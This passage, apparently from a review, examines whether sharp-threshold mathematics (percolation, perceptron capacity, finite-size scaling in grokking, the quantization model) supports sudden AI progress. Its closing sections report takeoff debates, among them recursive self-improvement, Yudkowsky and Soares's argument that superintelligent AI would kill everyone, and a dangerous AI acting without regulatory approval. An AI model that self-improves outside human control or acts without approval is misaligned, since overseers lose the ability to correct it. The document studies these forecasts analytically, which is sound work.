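The durations in the table assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the current rate is only threefold, every duration is 1.4 times as long as the table shows.

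| Window | Factor in p | Time if a = 1 | Time if a = 0.5 | Time if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-skill benchmark, 1,000,000 skills | 1.004 | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days |
| Five-skill benchmark, 1,000 skills | 1.14 | 1 month | 2 months | 11 months |
| Connectivity, 1,000,000 points | 1.32 | 2 months | 4 months | 22 months |
| One particular five-skill task | 3.2 | 9 months | 18 months | 8 years |

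The exponent a matters about as much as the choice of property. Connectivity has a sharp threshold and the single five-skill task has a coarse one, yet connectivity at a = 0.1 takes longer to cross its window than the single task does at a = 1. An exponent above 1 narrows the window. In Nayak and Varshney's example, requiring a minimum number of co-occurrences narrows the single task's window to an 8% increase in texts. Since their model and dataset grow in equal proportion, that is about 17% more compute, or five weeks.

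For any fixed a, a threshold that is sharp in p is also sharp in compute, because F^(1/a) tends to 1 whenever F does. Under other relations between p and compute, it may not be. Suppose p is proportional to the logarithm of compute, counted in operations. Starting at 10^20 operations, a 1.32-fold rise in p would then require 10^26.4 operations, a 2.5-million-fold increase that would take about ten years. There is some reason to consider a logarithmic relation, since Ruan and colleagues found that the main component of benchmark scores rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. But a benchmark score is not a link probability, and nobody has measured how any candidate for p depends on compute.

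### Finite-size scaling

Physicists have the same problem when they simulate a magnet or a fluid, because the simulated system is finite and its transition always looks somewhat rounded. They use finite-size scaling, which means measuring the same curve at several system sizes and checking whether it changes with size as it would for a true transition. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies this to a model of associative memory. As the number of units grows, recall falls more steeply at a critical memory load, and the curves for different sizes cross at nearly the same load. If the transition were only an artefact of small systems, the steepening would stop.

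In the simplest case, a success rate near a threshold p_c has the form

success rate = F((p − p_c) · N^(1/ν)),

where N is the system size, F is one curve shared by all sizes and ν is a constant that sets how fast the window narrows. For a majority vote, p_c is 0.5, ν is 2, and F is a cumulative normal distribution. A vote of 100 components at p = 0.55 and one of 10,000 at p = 0.505 both succeed about 84% of the time. If one plots the success rate against (p − 0.5)√N, the curves for all sizes lie on top of one another, which physicists call data collapse.

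Collapse alone is not evidence of a sharp threshold, because curves for a coarse threshold can collapse too. For example, the curves for containing a triangle coincide when plotted against pN, which amounts to dividing p by the threshold's location. Lubana and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling for their √|K| collapse. For curves with a sharp threshold to coincide, the region around the critical point must also be magnified by an amount that grows with the system.

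How hard it is to detect the narrowing depends on the rate.

| Relative window shrinks as | Example | Growth in size that halves the window |
|---|---|---|
| N^(−1/2) | Majority vote | 4-fold |
| N^(−1/3) | Onset of the giant component | 8-fold |
| 1/log N | Connectivity | From N to N² |
| Constant | Containing a triangle | None |

Going from 40-digit to 80-digit addition should shrink the window by 29% under the first law and by 16% under the third. With a few hundred seeds per size, a 16% change would be difficult to distinguish from no change. The logarithmic rate that the general theorem guarantees is therefore nearly impossible to test on networks, but testing the faster rates of particular models is feasible.

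Nayak and Varshney's formula for decoding errors makes a prediction of this faster kind. It comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. When a message loses a share ε of its L symbols, the share that the decoder fails to recover is approximately

v · Q(√L · (ε* − ε)/α),

where ε* is the critical share of losses, α is a constant that depends on the code, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The decoder either recovers nearly everything or stalls with a share v still missing, and Q is the chance that it stalls. Going from a 5% to a 95% chance takes a change in ε of 3.29α/√L. With α = 0.5, for illustration, the window is 0.052 wide at 1,000 symbols and 0.0052 at 100,000.

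In the language-model version, the symbols are concepts and ε is only a mathematical device, which Nayak and Varshney set to 0.5 for convenience. The number of texts per concept determines the critical share ε*. Their formula therefore predicts that the width of the window, measured in texts per concept, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of concepts, so a hundred times as many concepts make it ten times narrower. Nayak and Varshney report only calculations, but one could test this prediction by training networks on artificial texts with a known list of concepts.

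Their formula also shows why an ordinary series of ever larger models is the wrong experiment for tracing the window of any one curve. Compute-optimal training keeps the number of texts proportional to the number of concepts, so L grows while the input, texts per concept, stays nearly constant. Each larger model is therefore on a steeper curve, but at about the same horizontal position.

### Tests on trained networks

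Several groups ran finite-size tests on small networks in 2026, mostly on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Bi and colleagues came closest to what a threshold argument needs. Their task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and the system size is the modulus (the number of hours), which is always a prime. The input they varied is the share of all possible sums that the network sees in training. They trained the same small transformer with 50 seeds for each combination of 13 moduli and 10 training shares, or 6,500 runs for addition alone.

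For each run they measured how strongly the network's internal representations concentrate in a few directions, which they treat as a sign that the network has found the structure of the task. This measure rose more steeply for larger moduli. They also calculated a ratio that describes the shape of the measure's distribution across seeds. If there is a common threshold, the curves of this ratio for different moduli should cross at one point, and they crossed at a training share of about 0.39.

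Bi and colleagues checked whether the peak variation between seeds keeps growing with the modulus or levels off. Continued growth fitted better, and by a wider margin in a second round with 11 closely spaced shares and moduli up to 397. They conclude that a smooth crossover is unlikely. The comparison uses one peak for each modulus and a single formula for levelling off, and they acknowledge that other formulas are possible. The crossing point also moved, from 0.390 in the first round to 0.418 in the second. This shift of 0.028 is within the spread of the first round's crossings but larger than the second round's spread of 0.019.

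There is decent evidence that the transition sharpens as this one task grows. This falls short of showing a sharp threshold in the theorems' sense, because Bi and colleagues did not establish how fast the window narrows. They describe the relevant exponent, estimated by data collapse, as unreliable on their grid of sizes. They also chose not to use test accuracy, arguing that it does not measure the network's internal organisation. But a threshold theorem concerns a property that each run either has or lacks, so the natural quantity to plot would be the share of the 50 seeds that pass an accuracy test. They also warn that, since the network stayed the same size throughout, its capacity could become the limiting factor at much larger moduli.

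Other experiments vary inputs less closely related to scale. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also studied modular addition but treated training time as the counterpart of temperature. With a modulus of 97, all 30 seeds reached 99% accuracy between the 170th and 182nd pass through the data, so the capability arrived at nearly the same time in each run. But because every run succeeded, this ensemble gives no meaningful curve of success rate against scale. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) varies the step size of the learning algorithm. Its curves for matrices of size 128 to 1,024 cross at a single critical step size and collapse onto one curve when rescaled. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a collapse over eight model sizes, but for bursts of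 activity in the training updates rather than for capabilities.

A successful collapse may also leave unclear which law produced it. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) fitted the prediction errors of pruned networks with both the power law given above and an exponential law from a different class of phase transitions, and the two collapsed the data about equally well. The power-law fits gave ν of about 8 or more. With ν = 8, a network has to grow 256-fold for the window to halve. Over the range of sizes that people can train many times, such a transition would look much like one that never narrows.

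No one seems to have published a finite-size test of a language model's success-rate curve. Zhao's monograph recommends treating emergence as a question about limits, and lists as an open problem whether finite-size scaling exponents can be proved for attention-based models beyond a simplified linear kind. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) states a scaling law for large language models as a hypothesis, with the parameter count N as the system size. It analyses models from several developers, ranging from Qwen-2.5-1.5B to a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in reasoning. These models differ in training data and architecture as well as size, so they do not form a controlled sequence. The range of sizes is also so small that a window shrinking as 1/log N would narrow by only 12% across it.

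## Learning problems with a proven sharp threshold

Experiments on trained networks can only suggest that a threshold is sharp, but mathematicians have proved it for a few simpler learning problems. For the oldest of these, they know the entire success-rate curve.

### Storing random patterns in one neuron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is a model of a single neuron. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct answer for each of M random inputs. The perceptron can store these M patterns if some choice of weights gets them all right. When the weights can be any real numbers, a counting argument that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that the probability of this is exactly the chance that M − 1 fair coins show at most N − 1 heads.

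With 2,000 patterns, the probability that a perceptron can classify them all correctly is 5% at 963 weights and 95% at 1,037. With 2 million patterns, the same rise happens between about 998,800 and 1,001,200 weights, so its width falls from 7.4% of the number of weights at the midpoint to 0.23%. The success rate therefore has a sharp threshold in the number of parameters. But the randomness comes from the data, not the training seed, and because the correct answers are assigned by coin toss, the perceptron can only memorise them.

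The Ising perceptron allows only the weights +1 and −1, which makes the problem far harder. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used a non-rigorous method from statistical physics to predict that its capacity is about 0.833 stored patterns per weight. Simple counting suggests 1 pattern per weight instead. Each pattern rules out half of the 2^N settings of the N weights, so the expected number of settings that survive M patterns is 2^(N−M), which stays above 1 until M reaches N. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the expected number is about 10^30, yet if the prediction is right, there is almost always no solution. Huang (2024) explains in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* that rare draws with enormous numbers of solutions dominate the average.

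### Why the threshold is sharp

Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, proved that the threshold is sharp without finding where it is. Xu's components are the 2^N possible patterns of plus and minus signs, each present with probability p, and the property is that no setting of the weights satisfies every pattern present. The assumptions of the threshold theorems hold by construction:

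- The patterns are independent because the model draws each one separately.
- The property is monotone because another pattern can only remove settings.
- The property is symmetric because flipping the signs of some inputs in all patterns, and of the matching weights, can turn any pattern into any other without affecting whether a solution exists.

Even so, the Friedgut–Kalai theorem does not settle the matter. The critical p is about 0.833N/2^N, and at so small a p the theorem's refined bound on the relative width does not shrink as N grows. Friedgut's later criterion covers graph properties, and this is not one. Xu therefore built on Hatami's extension of it:

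1. If the threshold were not sharp, the probability would rise slowly somewhere in the window, and the total influence there would be small.
2. Small total influence implies that some small set of k patterns makes storage almost impossible when added to the random ones.
3. Symmetry implies that those k patterns are hardly special. Write them as the rows of a table with N columns. In a typical random table, every possible column of signs appears about equally often. Reordering columns and flipping signs therefore turns one typical table into nearly any other, apart from a small share of the entries in each row.
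4. Those leftover differences matter, because some patterns are only just satisfied. Xu makes up for them by adding many more than k random patterns, though still a vanishing share of the number already present.
5. A tiny relative increase in p therefore makes storage almost impossible, so the threshold is sharp after all.

The third step needs the word "typical" because a few components can sometimes be enough to produce the property. When N is odd, no setting of the weights can satisfy both a pattern and its opposite, so such a pair is enough, just as three edges are enough for a triangle. But small sufficient sets make a threshold coarse only if they appear often enough, and with 101 weights the expected number of opposite pairs near the threshold is about 10^(−27).

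Xu's bound on the window is useless at any realistic size. It allows p to grow by a factor of 1 + (ln ln N)^(−1/10), and it covers the rise from 5% to 95% only if ln ln N is at least 20^10, or about 10^13. The real window may be far narrower. In the symmetric version of the problem, where each total must lie between two limits, Dylan Altschuler showed that the window is at most of order log N patterns wide.

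In the Ising perceptron, monotonicity holds for adding data, which makes the task harder, but not for adding parameters. This complicates treating N as the scale of a model. Enlarging a perceptron with real weights never makes it worse at storing patterns, because the extra weights can be set to zero. Binary weights can't be zero, and each new one changes the weighted sum for every pattern, so a larger Ising perceptron can fail on patterns whose shorter versions a smaller one could store.

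### Where the threshold is

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that below the predicted capacity the chance that a solution exists does not fall to zero, provided that a certain function behaves as its plots suggest. The chance could still have stayed at, say, 30%. Xu's theorem and a later one by Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun ruled this out, because with a sharp threshold the chance is intermediate only over a narrow range of densities. Huang then proved the matching upper bound on the capacity, under a similar numerical condition.

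*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, July 2026) claims a computer-assisted proof of both conditions and places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Some constants in an early version of the lower-bound proof failed the computer check, and Shmalo replaced them. He says nobody has yet peer-reviewed the proof or reproduced it independently.

Nakajima and Sun also showed that the threshold is the same for a wide class of random inputs, including normally distributed numbers and plus and minus signs. But the inputs have to be independent of one another, which pixels and words are not. Even mild dependence can make the method fail. *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs* (2023) studies how to split a graph in half so that every point has clearly more neighbours on its own side. Each edge affects the constraints on both its endpoints, and the paper describes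 the perceptron techniques as apparently unsuited to the problem for that reason. The problem does have a sharp threshold, but proving it took a different argument.

### Recovering a sparse signal

The perceptron's threshold concerns the probability that a solution exists. In sparse regression, the quality of the best possible answer jumps as well. Out of d unknown numbers, k equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Each measurement multiplies all the unknowns by random, normally distributed numbers, adds them up and includes some noise of variance σ². Galen Reeves, Jiaming Xu and Ilias Zadik proved in 2019 that the critical number of measurements is

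n* = 2k ln(d/k)/ln(1 + k/σ²).

The problem shows an all-or-nothing phenomenon as d and k go to infinity, provided k grows much more slowly than d and the noise is low enough. Slightly more than n* measurements are enough to recover almost all the positions of the ones, but with slightly fewer, no method does appreciably better than guessing.

For a million unknowns, 100 ones and σ² = 1, the formula gives 399. Specifying the positions of the ones takes about k ln(d/k) = 921 units of information, and one measurement supplies at most ½ ln(1 + k/σ²) = 2.31 units, so at least 399 measurements are necessary. A measurement supplies that maximum only if earlier measurements don't help predict its result. If the first 200 measurements had revealed half of the ones, later measurements would be partly predictable and would supply less, so 399 could not be enough. In the limit, n* measurements are just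 enough, so the early measurements must reveal almost nothing about the positions.

The jump depends on every non-zero value being the same size. By the same count, if 50 of the 100 values were 10 instead of 1, the large ones would become recoverable at about 215 measurements and the small ones at about 252. With many different sizes, recovery would happen in many small steps and look gradual.

### In-context learning with linear attention

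Yue Lu and colleagues (2024) analysed a problem closer to language models in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. The network uses linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers. Its input contains examples of a linear rule with d coefficients, and it has to apply the rule to a new case. They let d go to infinity while the number of examples per input and the number of different rules in training grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences grows as d². The network tends to memorise the rules if training contains few different ones, but learns to work out new rules if it contains many.

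The transition between the two comes at about d training rules, partly for a geometric reason. If k random rules are used and k is below d, they span only k of the d possible directions, and on average a fraction 1 − k/d of a new rule's squared length lies outside them. Even with unlimited training data and long inputs, training does not teach the network to handle the missing directions. For d = 1,000, the resulting error is 50% of its maximum at 500 rules, 10% at 900 and zero from 1,000 onwards. So in this limit the transition point is exact, but the error falls to zero linearly, without a jump.

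This model is simple to train because finding the best parameters is an ordinary least-squares problem. The theory omits a transformer's nonlinear parts and assumes independent random inputs, but Lu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments with full transformers.

### Random grammars

The Random Language Model is a model of text, but the evidence for its sharp transition falls short of a proof. It consists of grammars in which a hidden symbol, such as "sentence", splits into two others, and so on until words appear. Each splitting rule has a random weight. A parameter called the temperature, ε, controls how unequal the weights are, and at low temperature a few rules dominate. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, lets the number of hidden symbols N go to infinity while ε falls, so that

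x = ε ln N

stays fixed. Above x = 1/8, the text's entropy per symbol (its unpredictability) grows with ln N. Below 1/8 it stays bounded, because the grammar keeps reusing a limited set of preferred rules.

The value 1/8 is the point below which the average weight no longer describes a typical grammar. The logarithm of each weight is normally distributed with variance 1/(2ε), and the average weight depends mainly on rules whose log weight is near 1/(2ε). A symbol has N² possible rules, and the largest log weight among them is about √(2 ln N/ε). This is less than 1/(2ε) exactly when x is below 1/8. The rules that contribute most to the average are then missing from a typical grammar, and the few largest weights dominate instead.

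*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) adds two earlier transitions as the temperature falls. Symbols with the same parent become correlated at x = 1, and some symbols become more common than others at x = 1/2. For a single splitting rule, these calculations rest on proven results about sums of random exponentials. But for a large body of text, the theory of the transition at x = 1/8 relies on an approximation that replaces the weights of a particular grammar with a restricted average. De Giuli lists a more complete treatment as future work.

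At finite N the transition is smooth, and it sharpens slowly as N grows because N enters mainly through its logarithm. At a fixed temperature, raising x by 10% means going from 10,000 hidden symbols to about 25,000. Adding symbols also moves the grammar towards less structured text, so enlarging the grammar does not improve it.

De Giuli compares the theory with how well four language models predict text as they see more context. The fits are good, but on ordinary web text they give N between 65 and 74, whereas the estimate from word frequencies is about 10,000. Changing one assumed coefficient removes the discrepancy and fits equally well, so the comparison is a weak test. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (Toji, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a transition, found by simulation, in a different kind of random grammar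 where rules depend on nearby symbols. Neither theory includes learning. De Giuli lists a version in which N and x emerge from training as an open direction.

### What exists and what an algorithm can find

A threshold for the existence of a solution limits every learner, but a particular learner may do much worse. For a perceptron with real weights, linear programming finds a solution whenever one exists, because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, which makes the set of solutions convex. There is no such guarantee with binary weights.

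The gap also appears when there is a real rule to learn. Suppose a hidden binary perceptron labels the examples and the learner must find its weights. In 2019, Jean Barbier and colleagues proved formulas for the lowest achievable error, which drops to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. The best efficient algorithm they considered needs about 1.5. The Lasso, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, needs roughly 2k ln d measurements to find the exact positions in the sparse signal.

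| Problem | Solution exists or is identifiable | Efficient methods succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, real weights | Up to 2 patterns per weight | Up to 2 |
| Random answers, binary weights | Up to 0.833 patterns per weight | Up to roughly 0.7, in experiments |
| Hidden rule, binary weights | From about 1.25 examples per weight | From about 1.5 |
| 100 ones among a million unknowns | From 399 measurements | From about 2,800 |

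Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that nearly all solutions of the Ising perceptron are isolated at every density of patterns, meaning that reaching another solution requires changing at least a fixed share of the weights. A solution with N weights only just satisfies about √N of the patterns. Changing a single weight breaks each of these with a fixed probability, so the chance that none breaks is of order e^(−c√N) for some constant c. This suggests that a search that changes a few weights at a time should fail.

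Yet efficient algorithms do find solutions, and other researchers have proved this for low densities. Physicists explain this by proposing that the algorithms find rare solutions in well-connected clusters rather than typical ones. Gong and Li's theorem supports this explanation. Combined with an earlier result, the theorem implies that for normally distributed inputs, any successful algorithm whose output changes little when the inputs change slightly almost always ends at one of the rare solutions. It is still not known how many patterns efficient algorithms can store, and knowing the capacity to nine decimal places does not settle this.

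Training can also add its own threshold. Martin Wainwright proved in 2009 that the Lasso's success at finding the exact positions has a sharp threshold. In the example, that threshold is at seven times the information-theoretically necessary number of measurements. Someone who tested only the Lasso would see a real sharp transition, but it would be a property of the method. The threshold in the peeling model of Liao and colleagues also depends on the learner, since one that can handle two unfamiliar skills at once reaches its jump with far fewer texts.

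The parity task of Baherwani and colleagues shows how far apart the two limits can be for a transformer. The network has to find the input bits that determine each output bit. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets of input bits. With eight input bits there are 256 possible sets, so 13 examples identify the right one at least 96% of the time. With 32 input bits, 37 examples do the same. The number of examples needed to identify the right set less than triples, but the networks went from learning every version of the task with eight input bits to failing at most versions with 32.

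Some learning problems therefore have sharp transitions, but each proof relies on specific assumptions, such as independent patterns, equal signal sizes or a particular algorithm. None of these proofs covers gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in training) on a deep network that learns from text. Extending them to a language model would require checking that their assumptions hold for the capability in question, and then showing that training finds the solutions that exist.

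## From threshold arguments to sudden AI progress

Suppose someone proved that a language model acquires a certain capability at a sharp threshold. That would still be a result about one capability. To get from there to a sudden change in AI as a whole, and in the world, an argument has to make six claims:

1. A model's skills form a random structure of the kind that the theorem covers.
2. Some property of that structure has a sharp threshold.
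3. An important capability depends on that property.
4. Many important capabilities cross their thresholds at about the same scale.
5. Training moves the input through the threshold window quickly.
6. The world feels the effects as soon as the capability exists.

There is little evidence for a random structure with a sharp threshold. Lubana and colleagues built the random links into their artificial language themselves, and Bi and colleagues saw a transition sharpen in only one small task. Nayak and Varshney tie capabilities to such a structure only by assuming that composition is transitive, yet they suggest that their results may help policymakers relate worrying capabilities to resources such as data and compute. This is one of the few attempts to draw a practical lesson about AI progress from threshold mathematics itself rather than from an analogy to it.

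How fast training crosses a window depends on how the link probability grows with compute, and nobody has measured that. The claims about many capabilities and about the world have separate problems.

### Many abrupt skills, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out what happens if every skill arrives abruptly but different skills arrive at different scales. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given unit or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used units first. The k-th unit helps with a share of predictions proportional to

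k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant, and each unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions it helps with. Adding up the units that a network still lacks after learning n of them gives an excess loss proportional to n^(−α).

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). Michaud and colleagues also assume that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each unit. A unit that helps with a tenth as many predictions then needs ten times as much data, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data. The loss follows a smooth power law in both cases, although every unit in the model has a perfectly sharp threshold.

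Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia language models. With that value, a network that has learned 10,000 units reduces its excess loss by only about 0.0008% when it learns the next one.

They also built a dataset on which the model works as intended. It contains 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. The loss on each subtask dropped at its own scale, while the average loss followed a power law.

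The evidence from language models is weaker. For most words, the loss improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions draw on many units. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 predictions by how they would change the network's parameters, and treated each group as a candidate unit. Group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

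Aggregation doesn't depend on the details of how skills are learned, though. In the domino model of *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learns skills strictly one after another, and the average loss still follows a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model with critical and subcritical regimes, and suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel. If so, even individual skills may not be learned abruptly.

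A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against skills being learned abruptly, and only weak evidence against many being learned at once. If a network that had learned 10,000 skills suddenly learned the next 1,000 together, its excess loss would fall by only 0.8%.

### When thresholds coincide

In the quantization model, a task improves abruptly if it needs a single unit or if the units it needs are close together in the learning order. A task that needs units ranked from 1,000 to 100,000 improves over a hundredfold increase in parameters, while one that needs units ranked from 10,000 to 11,000 improves over an increase of only 10%. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes related work in which multiplying the success rates of smoothly improving skills can also make a capability improve steeply, as in the ten-step question. This multiplication does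 not explain why many capabilities would rise together.

A shared prerequisite could cause sudden progress. If the thresholds of 1,000 capabilities were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale across a thousandfold range of compute, each doubling of compute would add about 100 capabilities. But if 500 of them also required a common skill, none of those 500 could appear before that skill did.

| Compute when the common skill arrives (start = 1) | Capabilities that appear with it |
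|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 32 | 250 |
| 500 | 450 |

When a prerequisite arrives, the size of the jump depends on how many capabilities lacked only that prerequisite. One that arrives early causes hardly any jump, even if half of all capabilities need it, because most of those still lack something else.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a historical case of such a backlog. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the necessary range of some 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ship.

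The quantization model gives a reason to expect small backlogs in language models. A skill that many capabilities use helps with many predictions, so a model should learn it early. A large backlog requires a widely useful skill that the model learns late, either because it is hard to learn, like the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied, or because it rarely helps predict the training data. Nobody knows whether any such skills remain to be learned.

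### Reactors, brains and other analogies

People who expect sudden jumps in AI progress have mostly argued by analogy with other systems. In the 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, drew what he called an "inexact analogy" between self-improving AI and the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's 57th layer raised k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, above 1. In the first critical run, k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase. At k = 0.9994, one neutron would have led to about 1,700 in total, on average, before the chain died out.

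The reactor resembles the skill graph more closely than Yudkowsky claims. In a sparse random graph, the mean degree c corresponds to the reactor's k, and the giant component appears when c passes 1. But nothing in the graph corresponds to the chain reaction's growth over time. The reactor argument depends on a repeating process, which a sharp threshold theorem does not describe.

Crossing the critical point determines whether growth continues, but the speed of growth depends on how far past that point the system gets and how long each generation takes. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, which took the reactor two minutes. If each generation of AI improved the next by the same factor and each generation took a week, doubling would take 22 years. With k = 1.06, it would take 12 weeks.

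Another difference is that neutrons don't change k during the run, while AI systems that help design better ones might raise k as they improve, or k might fall as the easy improvements run out. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for this whole process, including the stage where humans still do almost all the work. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky proposed formalising the returns on such investment, so that each side could say which versions of its view were already refuted by historical evidence. Such a theory would describe feedback and wouldn't need a random graph.

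Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the reactor in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question "Probably." Their main evidence is that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans went to the moon. They think nobody knows how far AI is from a comparable threshold. They name long-term memory and continual learning among the possible missing pieces, and either would be a late shared prerequisite. They add that thresholds make it more urgent to act early, but that their broader argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone doesn't rely on them.

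The comparison with chimpanzees has the same weakness as a score curve from one seed. Evolution produced a single human lineage, so we can see that a large gap opened but not how wide the threshold window was. Size alone can't fully explain the gap either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, based on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That is about five successive fourfold increases, and presumably not every one brought a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

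In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), part of the series "More Is Different for AI", Jacob Steinhardt makes a more modest claim. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by greater scale and reserves "phase transition" for sharp ones. His four main examples are machine learning itself, which cheap storage made practical by about 1995; deep neural networks, around 2015; the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to pick up tasks from a prompt, in 2020; and grokking, in 2021. For instance, GPT-3's translation score rose from 5 to 25 points as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters.

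Because the gaps between these dates shrink, Steinhardt expects trends to break more and more often. He concedes that selection bias probably skews the list towards recent events. Machine learning also took a decade or more to spread, so a change can be emergent in his sense without being sudden. His argument does not use a threshold theorem.

The wiki page *Sudden emergence* describes Ben Garfinkel's distinction between two kinds of jump. "Sudden emergence" is a jump from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones, and an "explosive aftermath" is a jump that begins once extremely capable systems exist. The random-graph argument would support sudden emergence if it worked, while the reactor analogy is mainly about an explosive aftermath.

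### The case for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. If AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind is nearly as useful, it will already have transformed the world by the time the stronger version arrives. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth averaging 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than today's growth of roughly 3%.

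A sharp threshold often doesn't make a slightly worse system much less useful. In the skill-graph benchmark with a 50% pass mark, for example, graphs just below and just above the threshold have almost the same score, so they are almost equally useful. A sharp threshold would count against Christiano's claim only if usefulness itself jumped there, as the size of the 3-core does.

The research group AI Impacts reached a similar position by looking at history. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), it found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing, though it treats the question as open. In response to the chimpanzee comparison, it argues that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, such as building rockets. It also suggests that much of human success may come from groups and language rather than individual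 brains.

AI Impacts also considers payoff thresholds, where gradual technical progress suddenly becomes valuable, as when boats get good enough to reach the next island. It responds with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gain per dollar is small when they get there. Bullet speed may still jump, however. In AI, heavy investment could likewise smooth the economic gains while pushing training through a threshold window faster. The argument also requires investors to know in advance that the threshold exists.

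AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) provides a base rate for sudden technological progress. It examined 38 technological trends and counted a jump as large if it was worth at least a century of progress at the previous rate. Twelve trends, or 32%, had at least one large jump that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard these figures as loose upper bounds. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 of 50 technologies would show a jump of this kind.

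Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, but the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

Thresholds contributed to some of the large jumps. Grace names nuclear weapons, which need a critical mass, as well as the transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean, so the first one was bound to beat aeroplanes by a wide margin. But the underlying technology improved step by step, so anyone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen the jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

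AI Impacts leaves out cases where a measure goes from zero to a positive number, because every new measure does that once. This matters for percolation, since the share of skills in the giant component is also zero until the threshold. AI Impacts answers that if the new thing is important, some broader and older measure should also jump, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. But in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes Yudkowsky's view that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after they become practical, while a dangerous AI would not need anyone's approval. If so, economic statistics could lag far behind capabilities.

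Neither side's best-known argument uses a sharp threshold theorem. Yudkowsky uses the mathematics of chain reactions as an analogy, Steinhardt and AI Impacts argue from past cases, and Christiano reasons about incentives. Their disagreements also concern different questions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but fast, and someone who doubts the first can still expect the second.

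### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks show both smooth and abrupt progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data insight on the index's trend. Another Epoch AI page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives about 15, and finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This is a change in slope rather than a jump. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), is 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

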